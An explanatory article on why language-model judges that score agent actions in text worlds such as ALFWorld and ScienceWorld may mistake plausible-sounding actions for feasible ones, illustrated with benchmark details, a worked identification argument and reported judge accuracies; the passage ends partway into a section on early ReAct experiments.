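# Why language-model judges look more competent in text worlds than in physical tasks

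## What is a text world, and what does a language-model judge do in one?

A text world is a simulated environment that describes its state in words and accepts actions as short typed commands. It works like an old text adventure game. The player reads that a room contains a desk and a lamp, types "go to desk 1", and reads what is on the desk. Researchers use text worlds to train and test agents, which here means programs built on a language model that choose one action after another to reach a goal.

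A language-model judge is a language model that scores an agent's single action, a step with its reasoning, or the final outcome. The score often serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the agent learns by trial and error to increase it. Most published results from text worlds are about agents, and an agent's success rate at finding good commands doesn't measure how well a judge can tell whether a command was good.

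### ALFWorld

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known text world for household chores. It has six types of task: put an object somewhere, put two objects somewhere, examine an object under a lamp, and clean, heat or cool an object before putting it away. It includes 3,553 training tasks and 274 held back for testing.

The project page, *Aligning Text and Embodied Environments for Interactive Learning*, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, shows one complete episode. The agent first reads that it is in the middle of a room with fourteen places to look, among them a safe, a bed, a desk and several drawers. Its task is to examine an alarm clock with the desk lamp. Four commands are enough:

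| Command | Reply |
|---|---|
| go to desk 1 | The agent arrives and reads a list of ten items on the desk, including "alarmclock 2" |
| take alarmclock 2 from desk 1 | A one-line confirmation that the agent now has the clock |
| go to sidetable 2 | The agent arrives and reads that a desk lamp and another alarm clock are there |
| use desklamp 1 | "You won!" |

No command fails in this example. If the agent had typed "take desklamp 1 from desk 1" while the lamp stood on the side table, the reply would have been "Nothing happens". Shridhar and colleagues use this reply for every failed command and also for commands that change nothing, so the agent cannot tell whether it misspelt an object's name or ran into a closed door. Some researchers explain the phrase to the agent in advance. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026), for example, includes instructions that the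 phrase marks an invalid action and that the agent should try something else.

Behind the prose, the game keeps its state as a set of logical predicates, which are short statements that hold or do not hold. Shridhar and colleagues give the example of a player who stands next to a closed microwave with a mug inside:

- at(player, microwave)
- in(mug, microwave)
- closed(microwave)
- openable(microwave)

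Each command has a fixed rule. "Open microwave" replaces closed(microwave) with open(microwave) and changes nothing else. A text generator then fills in a template to describe the change to the agent. The example doesn't record the mug's width or its position in the microwave.

ALFWorld is unusual because each of its text games has a matching 3D version, so researchers can run an agent on the same chore in both forms. Shridhar and colleagues built each game from a scene in ALFRED, an earlier benchmark of household tasks set in 120 rooms in a 3D simulator called THOR. In the 3D version, the agent gets camera images and has to issue small actions such as "move ahead", "rotate left" and "pick up". In the text version, a single command like "heat" combines several actions, such as putting the object in the microwave and turning the microwave on.

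### ScienceWorld

*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to elementary-school science. Its world is a house with ten connected locations, including a kitchen, a workshop and a greenhouse, and up to 200 types of object. The 30 tasks cover ten curriculum topics, such as changes of state, electrical circuits, friction and plant genetics. Each task has many variations, for a total of 7,200, which change details such as the substance to melt or the room where the agent starts.

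The simulation is more detailed than ALFWorld's. Objects have temperatures and pass heat to whatever shares their container, a light bulb works only in a proper circuit, and a plant without water dies. There are 25 kinds of action and roughly 200,000 ways to combine them with objects at any step, though only a small share of these combinations make sense. Still, Wang, Jansen and colleagues picked topics that suited text and did not depend on fine-grained spatial reasoning. Friction, for example, appears only as a block on a one-dimensional slope, with the block's position reported as a percentage of the way down.

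Scores run from 0 to 1 and rise in stages as the agent meets subgoals. In one task, the agent must find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. It finds the fork, wires it into a circuit with a battery and a red bulb, and checks whether the bulb lights up. It then puts the fork in a blue box if the bulb lights up and a green box if it doesn't. The score reaches 1.0 when the fork is in the right box. ALFWorld, by contrast, normally rewards only the finished task.

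Both worlds are still in regular use, although ALFWorld is nearly too easy to be a useful test of acting. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on top of Mistral-7B, a small open model, but did not test a judge. The agent completed 96% of ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms and 97% in unfamiliar ones. On ScienceWorld it scored 80 and 75.

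### The valid-action list

Both worlds can also give the agent a valid-action list, which contains the commands that are executable in the current state. Papers on ALFWorld usually call these "admissible" actions. With the list, the agent can choose a command instead of having to come up with one.

The list is close to what the game itself uses to process commands. The general code of TextWorld, the engine that ALFWorld builds on, looks up each typed command among the valid ones. If it finds the command, it applies the matching rule; if not, the state stays the same. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stacked Hierarchical Attention for Text-based Games* defines the same set by the game's response, counting an action as valid if it does not lead to "meaningless feedback", such as "Nothing happens".

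The experimenter decides whether the agent sees the list. The ALFWorld prompt in *AdaStep* (2026) includes it at every step, with an instruction to choose from it. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) covers both conditions. Without the list, the agent gets only general command forms, such as "heat (object) with (receptacle)", and has to work out which objects and places fit.

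Wang, Jansen and colleagues report that their ScienceWorld agents often produced "plausible but invalid actions", and all but two of the agents they tested relied on a list of valid commands. One agent, a language model trained on expert demonstrations, scored zero when it had to word its own commands. The researchers then had it rank several candidate commands and ran the highest-ranked one that was on the list. That model was small and old by today's standards, so its failure rate is weak evidence about current agents, but the remedy is still in use. The list worked less well in ALFWorld, where Shridhar and colleagues found that the first agents they trained with it overfitted "without learning affordances, commonsense, or pre-conditions" (an affordance is what an object lets you do with it).

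The list of valid commands is also a feature of the text version. A comment in the public code for *ALFWorld* (2021), by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, notes that the valid commands are not available in the 3D version. This limit is specific to the standard package. *GTR-Turbo* (2025) describes agents that work from ALFWorld's images and lose a point for every action outside an admissible set. But someone has to supply that set, because a real kitchen has no built-in list of valid actions.

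### What the judge reads and what it returns

A reward that arrives only at the end of an episode is hard to learn from. If an agent types forty commands and fails, the reward doesn't show which one was the mistake. Judges are meant to fill this gap by scoring each step.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, print the full prompt of such a judge for ALFWorld. The agent in their set-up is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, and the judge is its larger sibling with 14 billion parameters. For each step the judge reads:

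- the agent's own prompt, with the observation and a numbered list of candidate commands;
- the agent's response, with its reasoning and the number it chose;
- the next observation, which is the game's reply once the command has run.

The judge must give a score of 1 if the step meets three conditions, and −1 otherwise. First, the action has to be appropriate for the observation and the goal; reasonable exploration counts as appropriate. Second, the reasoning has to be relevant and free of contradictions and invented objects. Third, the chosen number has to be in the list, and the next observation has to be consistent with the action. The judge writes out its reasoning before giving the score.

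To turn scores into a reward, Wang, Xie and colleagues query the judge several times about the same step and combine the average with the result of the whole episode:

R = O + (λ/m) × (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₘ)

Here R is the reward for the step, O is 1 if the episode succeeded and −1 if it failed, each S is one verdict of the judge, m is the number of verdicts (three in their experiments), and λ sets the judge's weight (1 by default). If the judge approves a step twice and rejects it once, the average verdict is 1/3, so the reward is 1.33 in a successful episode and −0.67 in a failed one. A step gets 0 if the judge approves it all three times in a failed episode or rejects it all three times in a successful one.

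The agent makes eight attempts at each task and learns from normalized rewards rather than from R directly. At each step number, the training program takes the rewards from all the attempts, subtracts their average and divides by their spread. When all eight attempts fail, O is −1 everywhere and the subtraction removes it, so any difference between the steps comes from the judge alone. The judge therefore influences what the agent learns most on the hardest tasks.

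The judge is also trained. Each verdict is rewarded with R × S, which favors approving steps whose combined reward is positive and rejecting those whose combined reward is negative. The outside check is the result of the episode, with no separate signal for whether the verdict on a particular command was right.

Other designs give the model less information. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), the model reads the ALFWorld history, the current observation, the list of valid actions and two candidate commands, and picks the better command. It chooses before either command has run, so it sees no result.

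### Three questions for a judge

"Was that a good action?" can mean at least three things. Does the action serve the goal? Can it be done? Did it work?

Suppose the goal is to warm up some leftovers, and the agent proposes to put the dish in the microwave.

**Plausibility** is how sensible the action's description sounds for the goal. This action sounds sensible, and anyone can judge that without seeing the kitchen.

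**Feasibility** is whether the agent can carry out the action in the actual state. Putting a dish in a microwave, for example, is feasible only if the door is open, the dish fits through it, and the agent can lift the dish.

**Appropriateness** is whether the action, if carried out, would serve the goal. Putting the dish in the microwave is a step towards warming the leftovers. If the goal were to chill them, the action would be just as feasible but inappropriate.

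The first of the three questions is whether an action is appropriate, and the second is whether it is feasible. The third is about what happened on a given attempt. A judge needs some evidence from afterwards to answer it, because a feasible action can still fail, for example if the dish slips. Plausibility is how sensible an action sounds from its wording. Judging plausibility doesn't settle any of the three questions, but it is useful to the extent that plausibility correlates with appropriateness and feasibility, as it mostly does in a text world. A plausibility reward is computed from plausibility alone, without any check on what the action did.

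The RLAnything judge does not fit that last definition neatly, because it reads the next observation. Its first condition is about whether the action is appropriate. Its final condition covers whether the action is feasible and whether it worked, but the text world already provides most of the information needed to judge both. If the numbered candidates are the game's valid commands, the judge can determine feasibility by checking that the number is on the list. It can tell whether the action worked by reading a sentence such as "You pick up the alarmclock 2 from the desk 1", which the game prints only when that is true. Because the judge combines all the conditions into one verdict of 1 or −1, the verdict alone does not show which of them it got right.

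A 3D simulator adds geometry, collisions and a camera view that the agent has to interpret. Shridhar and colleagues point out that a large pot may not fit in a microwave in the simulator, even though the text game would let the agent put it there. A real robot adds physical contact and motor control, so whether an action is feasible depends on the particular arm and gripper as well as the kitchen.

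## Why does a plausible action nearly always work in a text world?

In a text world, a command fails only for reasons that the programmers wrote into the rules. In ALFWorld, most of those reasons concern where things are and whether they are open. A plausible command usually names an object that is there and a suitable place for it, so it rarely breaks a rule. An action in a real kitchen can fail in many more ways, few of which are apparent from its wording.

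Language models do produce text-world commands that fail, as the early ScienceWorld agents did. But Shridhar and colleagues' examples of what leaves an ALFWorld agent stuck are mistakes in wording, namely bad grammar and wrong object names. Putting the mug in the microwave can be a good idea even if the agent doesn't use the form the game requires, "put mug 1 in/on microwave 1". A command with the right form and the right object names has few other ways to fail.

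### The rules check a few yes-or-no facts

A precondition is a fact that must be true before a command can run. ALFWorld has eleven types of command, two of which ("examine" and "inventory") only return information. The others depend on yes-or-no facts like those in the earlier mug example. "Take mug 1 from microwave 1" works if the player is at the microwave, the door is open and the mug is inside. A judge can track these facts by reading, since the game reports each change in a sentence.

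Text worlds mostly leave out size, weight, reach and grip. In the mug example, no predicate covers how heavy the mug is or whether it is full enough to spill. Text worlds also simplify hidden objects. In ScienceWorld, opening a container reveals its contents, whereas in a real cupboard, a cereal box at the front can hide a cup even when the door is open.

Shridhar and colleagues also left out some of ALFRED's messier chores, in which the agent slices food or uses a portable container such as a bowl.

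### One command replaces a chain of motions

The ALFWorld command "go to" hides even more physical detail than "heat" does. In text, it changes the player's location. In 3D, a controller looks up the destination on a ready-made map of the room, computes the shortest path, and issues a series of small moves and turns. The controller doesn't check whether the moves are working as it goes, so a collision can make the whole trip fail.

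Wang, Jansen and colleagues count this kind of abstraction among the advantages of text. In their example, an agent can go to the kitchen in one action instead of putting a hand on the doorknob, turning it, pulling the door, letting go and walking through. If a robot succeeds at each of these five motions 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, it gets through the door about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). "Go to kitchen" sounds equally sensible whether the chance of success is 77% or 100%.

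Leaving out details like the doorknob is reasonable when training an agent to plan. But it removes most of the ways an action could be infeasible, so it weakens a test of whether a judge can recognize feasible actions.

### The description is always correct

When the text game prints "On the desk 1, you see a mug 1", there is a mug on the desk. The program generates that sentence from the same predicates that determine whether "take mug 1 from desk 1" will work, so the description can't contradict the rules.

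In the 3D version, Shridhar and colleagues give their agent sentences of the same form, but an object detector supplies the contents. They fine-tuned this detector on 50,000 images from the simulator to recognize 73 classes of object. If it mistakes a bowl for a mug, the agent reads that there is a mug on the desk and tries to take it, which is sensible given the false description. A judge that reads only the transcript sees the same text it would see if the mug were there.

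### The list removes impossible commands, and failures are cheap

The valid-action list goes further, because it removes impossible commands before the agent chooses. The sample program in Shridhar and colleagues' public code picks a command from the list at random, yet it only attempts actions that the game will accept.

Wang, Jansen and colleagues ran a random agent of this kind on ScienceWorld. On 29 of the 30 tasks, it averaged between 0.00 and 0.07 out of 1. The exception was finding a non-living thing and putting it in a box, where it scored 0.63. So an agent with the list can take only feasible actions and still make almost no progress. Because the list ensures feasibility, the agent's score mostly measures whether it picks appropriate actions.

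Researchers have a practical reason to provide the list. Shridhar and colleagues first tried to train an agent by trial and error, rewarding it for finishing the task and having it build each command one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They estimated the chance of randomly generating a valid ten-token command at about 7 in 10⁴⁴. Modern language models start from a much better position, but the list is still used. The standard ScienceWorld training prompt in *State2State* (2026), also written for an agent that acts, explains the general command forms and then lists the "Current available actions".

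If an impossible command does get through, it does little harm. An ALFWorld agent that reads "Nothing happens" can try again until it has used up its 50 steps. When a command failed, the agent built by Shridhar and colleagues generated alternatives and tried the five best in order until one worked. Without these retries, its success rate in the text version fell from 40% to 19% in familiar rooms. In ScienceWorld, invalid commands don't count as steps at all. Mistakes are also safe there, since the agent can't burn itself while boiling something over a campfire.

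Harmless failures can hide a judge's mistakes because many studies check the judge against the result of the whole episode. In a text world, an agent can suggest several impossible actions, recover from each one, and finish the task. A judge that approved all of those suggestions then looks right because the episode succeeded. In a physical kitchen, the first failed attempt might break the mug, and every later step that needs the mug would fail too.

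### The pot and the microwave

Shridhar and colleagues mention the large pot and the microwave only in passing, and they report no trial with a pot. But the action is easy to trace through a text world, a simulator and a robot.

In the text game, the agent stands at the open microwave with the pot and types "put pot 1 in/on microwave 1". According to Shridhar and colleagues, the game allows certain objects to go into any receptacle. It doesn't check whether the pot is narrow enough to fit through the opening. It confirms that the agent has put the pot there and records that as the pot's new location.

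In THOR, the simulator behind ALFWorld's 3D version, whether an object can go in a receptacle depends on which action the agent uses. THOR has a ready-made action called PutObject, and Ai2's documentation page *receptacle object types* lists what each receptacle accepts. The microwave accepts nine types of object, including mugs, plates and potatoes, but not pots, so using PutObject to put a pot in the microwave fails by default.

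This is another rule, although it looks like physics. The list has one entry per type of object, so it excludes small pots as well as large ones. A programmer can make PutObject ignore the list with a setting called forceAction. Alternatively, the agent can pick up the pot, move its hand and let go, and simulated gravity then determines where the pot lands. Ai2 describes this method as more accurate, but the same attempt can have different results. A judge could get every PutObject case right by memorizing the list, without working out whether one object fits inside another.

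A robot has no list to consult. Suppose the opening is 21 cm high and the pot is 19 cm tall. By those measurements the pot fits, but if the gripper holds it by the rim from above and needs 5 cm of space, the two together are 24 cm tall, which is too tall. The robot might manage by gripping the side handles, provided that its arm can hold the weight at that distance and the handles clear the door frame. It also has to see the opening properly, and its own arm may be blocking the camera. If it misjudges any of this, the pot can tip over or jam.

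The sentence "put the pot in the microwave" is the same in all three cases, so a judge that relies only on the sentence must give the same verdict each time.

Putting a large glass casserole dish in a microwave sounds sensible, but it may not fit. The dish is a better example than a metal pot, because a judge with some common sense might object to putting metal in a microwave before considering size.

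### Other benchmarks settle some constraints in advance

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GroundAct*, make a broader complaint about benchmarks for household agents. They argue that existing benchmarks do part of the reasoning on the agent's behalf, so a good score shows that the agent can carry out an action whose constraints someone else has already dealt with. They describe three ways in which this happens:

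- **Properties of objects.** ALFRED and ALFWorld tell the agent which object to use, so it never has to find the heaviest box or the hottest pan. BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of 1,000 everyday activities in simulation, covers more properties but still relies mainly on yes-or-no states such as open or closed and clean or dirty.
- **Tools.** In PARTNR, which tests planning for household tasks, and EmbodiedBench, which tests models that act from camera images, actions that would require a tool are available from the start. The agent doesn't have to notice that it needs a cloth before it can wipe a table.
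- **Help from others.** In PARTNR and some other benchmarks with several agents, the agents work together because the instruction says so or because it saves time. They don't have to work out that an object is too heavy for one of them.

ALFWorld's goals name only a kind of object, as in "put a clean cloth in bathtubbasin", and the agent can use any cloth it finds. Identifiers appear in the commands, so Wang, Li and colleagues are slightly wrong when they write that ALFWorld's instructions name objects by identifier, as in "put mug_1 on desk_1". Their main point still holds, because the agent never has to compare the weights of two objects to find the right one.

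GroundAct is a useful counterexample because it is itself a text environment. One of its tasks is to clear a workbench that has a coffee mug, a 50 kg cable spool and a coffee stain on it. The agent can lift the mug, but it needs a partner for the spool, which is over its load limit, and a cloth for the stain. The instruction doesn't mention these requirements, or that the agent has a "clean" action only while it is holding a cloth.

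In this environment, whether a plausible action is feasible can depend on a number, such as an object's weight. A single agent that can carry 50 kg can follow the instruction "Move the cabinet to the warehouse" if the cabinet weighs 30 kg, but not if it weighs 150 kg. Agents did worse on most tasks of this kind than on plain instructions. So designers can make plausible actions fail in a text world by adding constraints that the wording doesn't reveal.

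Text worlds can include only some physical constraints. To keep their simulation fast, Wang, Li and colleagues left out coordinates and collision detection. The spool is too heavy to lift because one number is larger than another, but it never gets stuck in a doorway. The researchers also tested only agents that act, so their results don't show whether a judge would notice that the spool is too heavy when someone else proposes to lift it.

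### Where ScienceWorld's physics gets in the way

A plausible action can go wrong more easily in ScienceWorld than in ALFWorld, because ScienceWorld's objects keep changing after a command has run. For example, putting a hot pan away in a wooden cupboard seems sensible, and the game accepts the command, but the cupboard may then catch fire, heat the rest of the kitchen and burn to ash.

With electrical circuits, a failure can be harder to notice. Connecting the workshop's solar panel to a light bulb is an obvious way to power the bulb. Every "connect" command can succeed and the bulb will still stay dark, because the panel produces power only outdoors. A judge would have to know where the panel is and remember that its location matters.

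Wang, Jansen and colleagues also make some obvious solutions fail on purpose. In some variations of the melting and boiling tasks, they disable the stove, so the agent has to find another source of heat. A judge that keeps recommending the stove in these variations is giving plausible advice that won't work.

Other tasks hide the names of objects. In the task with the metal fork, an agent could skip the experiment and rely on what it knows about metal. So a second version of the task calls the object something like "unknown substance B" and gives it randomly generated properties. The agent can still do either "put it in the blue box" or "put it in the green box", but the two now sound equally good, and only the experiment shows which is right.

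In most of these examples, the plausible action is feasible but inappropriate. The agent can wire up the solar panel indoors or put the unknown substance in the wrong box, but neither helps with the task. ScienceWorld is no better than ALFWorld for questions about size, grip and reach, because its topics don't cover them.

The scoring also restores some of the advantage of sounding sensible, because an agent can earn partial credit for doing the obvious thing. Each task has between 2 and 15 optional subgoals, such as turning on the stove, which add to the agent's score and steer it towards the standard solution. In an easy mode, containers are open from the start, flower pots are watered automatically and the agent can teleport between rooms.

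### Why the test can't tell the two judges apart

A judge that scores 95% in a text world might be good at recognizing what is feasible, or only at recognizing what sounds sensible. Statisticians would call this an identification problem, because both explanations predict the same score, so the score can't show which one is true.

Take a set of test cases, each of which is an action proposed in a particular state. For case i, let Pᵢ be 1 if the action is plausible and 0 if it isn't, and let Fᵢ be 1 if the action is feasible and 0 if it isn't. Let a be the share of cases in which the two agree:

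a = (number of cases where Pᵢ = Fᵢ) / (number of cases)

A judge that considers only plausibility always answers Pᵢ. It is right exactly when Pᵢ = Fᵢ, so its score is a. A perfect judge of feasibility scores 1, so understanding feasibility can raise the first judge's score by at most 1 − a. If a is 0.95, a judge with no grasp of feasibility scores only five percentage points below a perfect one.

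Suppose a judge sees the same descriptions of 100 proposed actions, 60 plausible and 40 implausible, in a text world and in a physical kitchen. It approves the 60 plausible ones both times.

| | Text world | Physical kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible and feasible | 57 | 36 |
| Plausible but not feasible | 3 | 24 |
| Implausible but feasible | 2 | 1 |
| Implausible and not feasible | 38 | 39 |
| **Score on all 100 actions** | **95%** | **75%** |
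| **Score on the 60 plausible actions** | **95%** | **60%** |
| **Impossible actions rejected among those 60** | **0 of 3** | **0 of 24** |

In the text world, the judge is right about the 57 plausible actions that work and the 38 implausible ones that don't, for a total of 95. In the kitchen, the corresponding numbers are 36 and 39, for a total of 75. The judge gives the same answers in both, but its total is lower in the kitchen because more of the plausible actions fail there.

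The 75% still overstates the judge's ability. More than half of its correct answers in the kitchen come from rejecting implausible actions, such as putting a pillow in the sink to cook dinner, which a capable agent rarely proposes. If the judge sees only the 60 plausible actions, it approves all of them, including the impossible ones, just as a program that always answers "yes" would. It then scores 95% in text and 60% in the kitchen.

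The valid-action list makes this worse. If the agent has to choose from the list and chooses only plausible commands, the three infeasible ones never come up in the text world. The judge approves all 57 remaining actions and scores 100%. Then a is 1, so the test cannot distinguish the judge of plausibility from a perfect judge of feasibility, no matter how many cases the researchers add.

A second judge that does check feasibility, but makes a random mistake in 5% of cases, would also average 95% on the 100 text-world actions, so no one could tell the two judges apart by that score. In the kitchen, the second judge would still score about 95%, while the first would drop to 75%.

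The five cases where plausibility and feasibility disagree could separate the two judges, but they are few and test a limited range of problems. In a text world, a plausible action typically fails because a door is closed or an object is in another room. A judge that catches every such failure has shown that it can keep track of doors and rooms, but not that it can tell whether a casserole dish fits through an opening, because the test included no such case.

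This argument is about the test and doesn't prove that any particular judge is bad at assessing feasibility. A judge with a high score in ALFWorld may be an excellent judge of real kitchens. How much the score should count depends on *a*, which can't be calculated from an agent's success rate because that rate counts all finished tasks, including those where the agent recovered from several failed commands. To find *a*, researchers would have to collect proposed actions, label how plausible each one sounds without looking at the outcome, and then run them all.

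## How good are the judges inside text worlds?

A small language model is a mediocre judge of actions in ScienceWorld without training, but it becomes a very good one after training on a few thousand examples from the game. The evidence from ALFWorld is harder to interpret because another language model supplied the correct answers.

The direct tests below used Qwen2.5 judges with 7 and 14 billion parameters, which are small and old by 2026 standards. The evidence about stronger models is indirect and comes from how well they predict a game's reply, how well they act, and how much they improve a plan by criticizing it.

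### Ranking actions in ScienceWorld

Banerjee (2026), in *CWM*, tested a judge built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Given a description of the state, the judge scores a candidate action by the probability it assigns to the action's words, rather than by writing a verdict. Before any further training, this score is almost purely a measure of plausibility, since it reflects how expected the words are in that context.

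The test has 605 cases. Each contains one right action and one or more wrong ones, and the judge succeeds if it ranks the right action first. The wrong actions come in three kinds:

- **Refusals (225 cases).** The game explicitly rejects the wrong actions, with a reply such as "you can't eat that".
- **Actions from other tasks (306 cases).** The wrong actions are valid in a different task but don't suit this one, such as heating water when the task is to cool it.
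- **One-word changes (74 cases).** The wrong action differs from the right one by a single word, such as "cool the water" in place of "heat the water".

Banerjee trained the judge in two ways. The conventional way is to label each action valid or invalid on its own. The other way is contrastive: the model sees one right action together with 16 wrong ones and learns to score the right one above all of them. The main part of the training loss is

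L = −log( e^(r/τ) / (e^(r/τ) + e^(w₁/τ) + … + e^(w₁₆/τ)) )

where r is the score of the right action, each w is the score of a wrong one, and τ is a constant, set to 0.6. With a single wrong action, scores of 2 for the right action and 1 for the wrong one give a loss of 0.17. If the scores are the other way round, the loss is 1.84. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the right action up relative to its rivals.

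| Right action ranked first | Random scores | Untrained judge | Conventional training | Contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 28.9% | 68.9% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Actions from other tasks | 24.8% | 85.9% | 92.2% | 95.4% |
| One-word changes | 59.5% | 48.6% | 86.5% | 93.2% |
| **All 605 cases** | **33.4%** | **75.0%** | **93.6%** | **96.0%** |

Most of the test measures whether an action suits the task, although Banerjee presents all of it as a measure of physical feasibility. Cooling water when the goal is to boil it, or heating it in a cooling task, is feasible but inappropriate. Actions borrowed from other tasks are included because they don't suit the current one, though some may also be impossible, for example because they name an object that isn't in the room. Only the refusals reliably test feasibility, and on those the untrained judge scores 68.9%, lower than its overall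 score.

Even the refusals are an imperfect test, because some refused actions, such as eating a thermometer, also sound silly. The 68.9% includes both these cases and the more useful ones, where the refused action sounds sensible.

After training, the judge gets 220 of the 225 refusal cases right with either method. The roughly 8,000 training pairs and the test cases come from different variations of the same tasks, so the judge had already trained on examples of ScienceWorld's refusals. The result is good evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn ScienceWorld's rules, but weak evidence about how it would do in a world with other rules.

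The one-word cases need some care because there are only 74 of them. The untrained judge probably can't tell "heat" from "cool" in these cases, but there is little sign that it prefers the wrong one. It got 36 of 74 right, about what a coin would get, and the chance that a right action outscored a wrong one was 0.504, where 0.5 is guessing. Banerjee concludes from the 48.6% accuracy that the untrained model does worse than chance because similar wording misleads it. But the random scorer's 59.5% looks like a lucky draw, since random scoring can't average more than 50% when every case has at least one wrong option. Contrastive training beat conventional training by five cases, 69 to 64.

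In a second experiment, the trained judge had to rank every command on the game's valid-action list at each step of a task. It put the expert's action first in only 14.5% of 534 steps, and in the top ten in 60.2%. On three families of tasks that were absent from the training data, the figures were 15.3% and 49.6%. (The conventionally trained judge put the expert's action first slightly more often on those, in 19.3% of steps.)

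All of those candidates are feasible, so this experiment tests only whether the judge can find the most appropriate one. The 14.5% figure understates that ability, because several actions may be equally good at a given step, and Banerjee notes that the best choice often depends on a longer plan. Still, the same kind of judge scores 96% on a short list of selected alternatives, so a judge's accuracy depends heavily on what the wrong answers are.

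### Scoring steps in ALFWorld

The judge in RLAnything instead approves or rejects individual steps. Wang, Xie and colleagues report its accuracy, but ALFWorld doesn't record which steps were good. So they had a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, assess each step eight times with the judge's prompt, and treated the majority verdict as correct.

The untrained judge agreed with those labels 47.0% of the time. Training it alongside the agent raised this to 52.4%, and also adjusting task difficulty during training raised it to 56.4%. Every verdict is either approval or rejection, so coin flips would average 50% agreement no matter how many steps the larger model approves.

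These numbers measure agreement between two language models. When Wang, Xie and colleagues replaced the larger model, which supplied the labels, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, agreement fell to 40.5% for the untrained judge and 52.2% for the trained one. When they kept the original labels but had the judge score the steps of a different agent, built on Llama-3.1-8B, agreement rose to 56.5% and 72.7%. The untrained judge's score therefore ranged from 40.5% to 56.5%, depending on which model supplied the labels and which agent took the steps.

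A result well below 50% could mean that the two models have different standards. If the smaller model approves most exploratory steps and the larger one rejects them, they will often disagree even though both understand the game. The overall percentage doesn't show whether the cause is different standards or incompetence, or how often either model recognizes an impossible command.

The other measure is how well the judge's step scores predict whether the attempt succeeded. It is more reliable because the game determines success. This measure rose 2.9 points after training, from 59.6% to 62.5%, while agreement with the larger model rose 9.4 points.

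The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Wang, Xie and colleagues gave the judge's own average verdict four times the usual weight in its training, agreement with the larger model rose from 55.5% to 57.4%, but accuracy about outcomes fell from 62.4% to 60.2%. Before training, their judge for a different domain, agents that operate a computer, agreed with its larger reference model on 86.0% of steps but had only 55.2% accuracy about outcomes. High agreement with a stronger model is therefore a poor substitute for checking a judge's verdicts against actual outcomes.

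### Predicting the game's reply

A judge that could predict the game's reply to a command would know whether the command will fail before it runs. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) uses this idea in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. One model predicts the next observation, and a second model, the critic, receives that prediction as if it were the current observation. If the prediction is wrong, the critic evaluates a situation that the command won't produce.

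Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured how accurate such predictions are. The scores below cover only prediction, not judging or choosing actions. Each model received the earlier commands and replies, along with the next command. For ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, it also received a full description of the starting state, which an agent wouldn't have. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the game's reply exactly and was right about whether the task was complete.

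| Exact predictions | ALFWorld, no examples | ALFWorld, three examples | ScienceWorld, no examples | ScienceWorld, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 67.1% | 13.1% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 56.9% | 45.8% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.7% | 77.0% | 56.8% | 73.1% |

GPT-5's exact-match score nearly doubled in ALFWorld and almost quadrupled in ScienceWorld after it was shown three examples. Three examples can't teach it much about kitchens, but they do show it how the game words its replies, so many of its original errors were probably in wording. Exact matching is therefore a poor test of whether a general-purpose model understands what a command will do.

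Other researchers score the meaning of the prediction instead. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* uses a language-model judge to compare the prediction with the true reply and decide whether the prediction captures what the action did. The judge has to reject predictions that add events, such as a cabinet opening when the agent has only walked up to it. This is much easier than judging feasibility, because the judge is given the correct answer.

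*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports that training raised a model's accuracy on 512 unseen ALFWorld examples from 16.8% to 76.2%. The trained model describes the next state in general terms and leaves out details such as item numbers, so this figure isn't comparable with the exact-match scores.

Fine-tuned models can predict a text world's exact replies almost perfectly. Li and colleagues recorded 40,000 episodes per game with GPT-4o as the agent and trained two small open models on them. Qwen2.5-7B then predicted 99.9% of replies in ALFWorld and 98.6% in ScienceWorld, and Llama-3.1-8B did about as well. Around 20,000 episodes were enough, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters already captured most of the rules. The ALFWorld predictor also stayed accurate in rooms and layouts that were new to it. A later survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) by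 Li, Wang and colleagues, also reports about 99%, but it cites this same experiment rather than a new one.

A model's 99.9% accuracy in ALFWorld shows only that it knows what is feasible in ALFWorld. The game lets an agent put the large pot in the microwave, so the right prediction is that the pot goes in. A model that predicted failure because of the pot's size would be marked wrong, so training on the game's replies rewards the model for ignoring size.

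The predictor also works less well for weak agents, whose off-task commands are the ones a judge most needs to catch. Li and colleagues had agents play ScienceWorld inside the predictor, then replayed the same commands in the real game. If the predictor is accurate, the replay should succeed about as often as the agent does when it plays the real game directly. When the predictor was trained on 4,000 of GPT-4o's episodes, the weaker GPT-4o-mini's replays succeeded only 49% as often as its direct play. Training on the same number of episodes from four agents raised this to 81%. Li and colleagues attribute the problem to weak agents' off-task commands, which look unlike the training data.

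They also used a predictor as a judge in WebShop, a simulated online store where a purchase ends the episode. Before the agent bought an item, the predictor judged whether the purchase would complete the task. If not, the agent kept shopping. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 61% to 62%. All seven agents improved, but more checks didn't always help. With up to 50, GPT-4-turbo's rate was 25.6%. This is a success in judging appropriateness, because the predictor has to decide whether the item is the right one to buy.

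### Early ALFWorld agents leaned on their examples

Agents' scores in ALFWorld have misled people before. ReAct, a popular prompting method from 2022, has the agent write down a thought between its actions. In ReAct's original ALFWorld experiments, every prompt began with two solved examples of the same type of task the agent had to solve.

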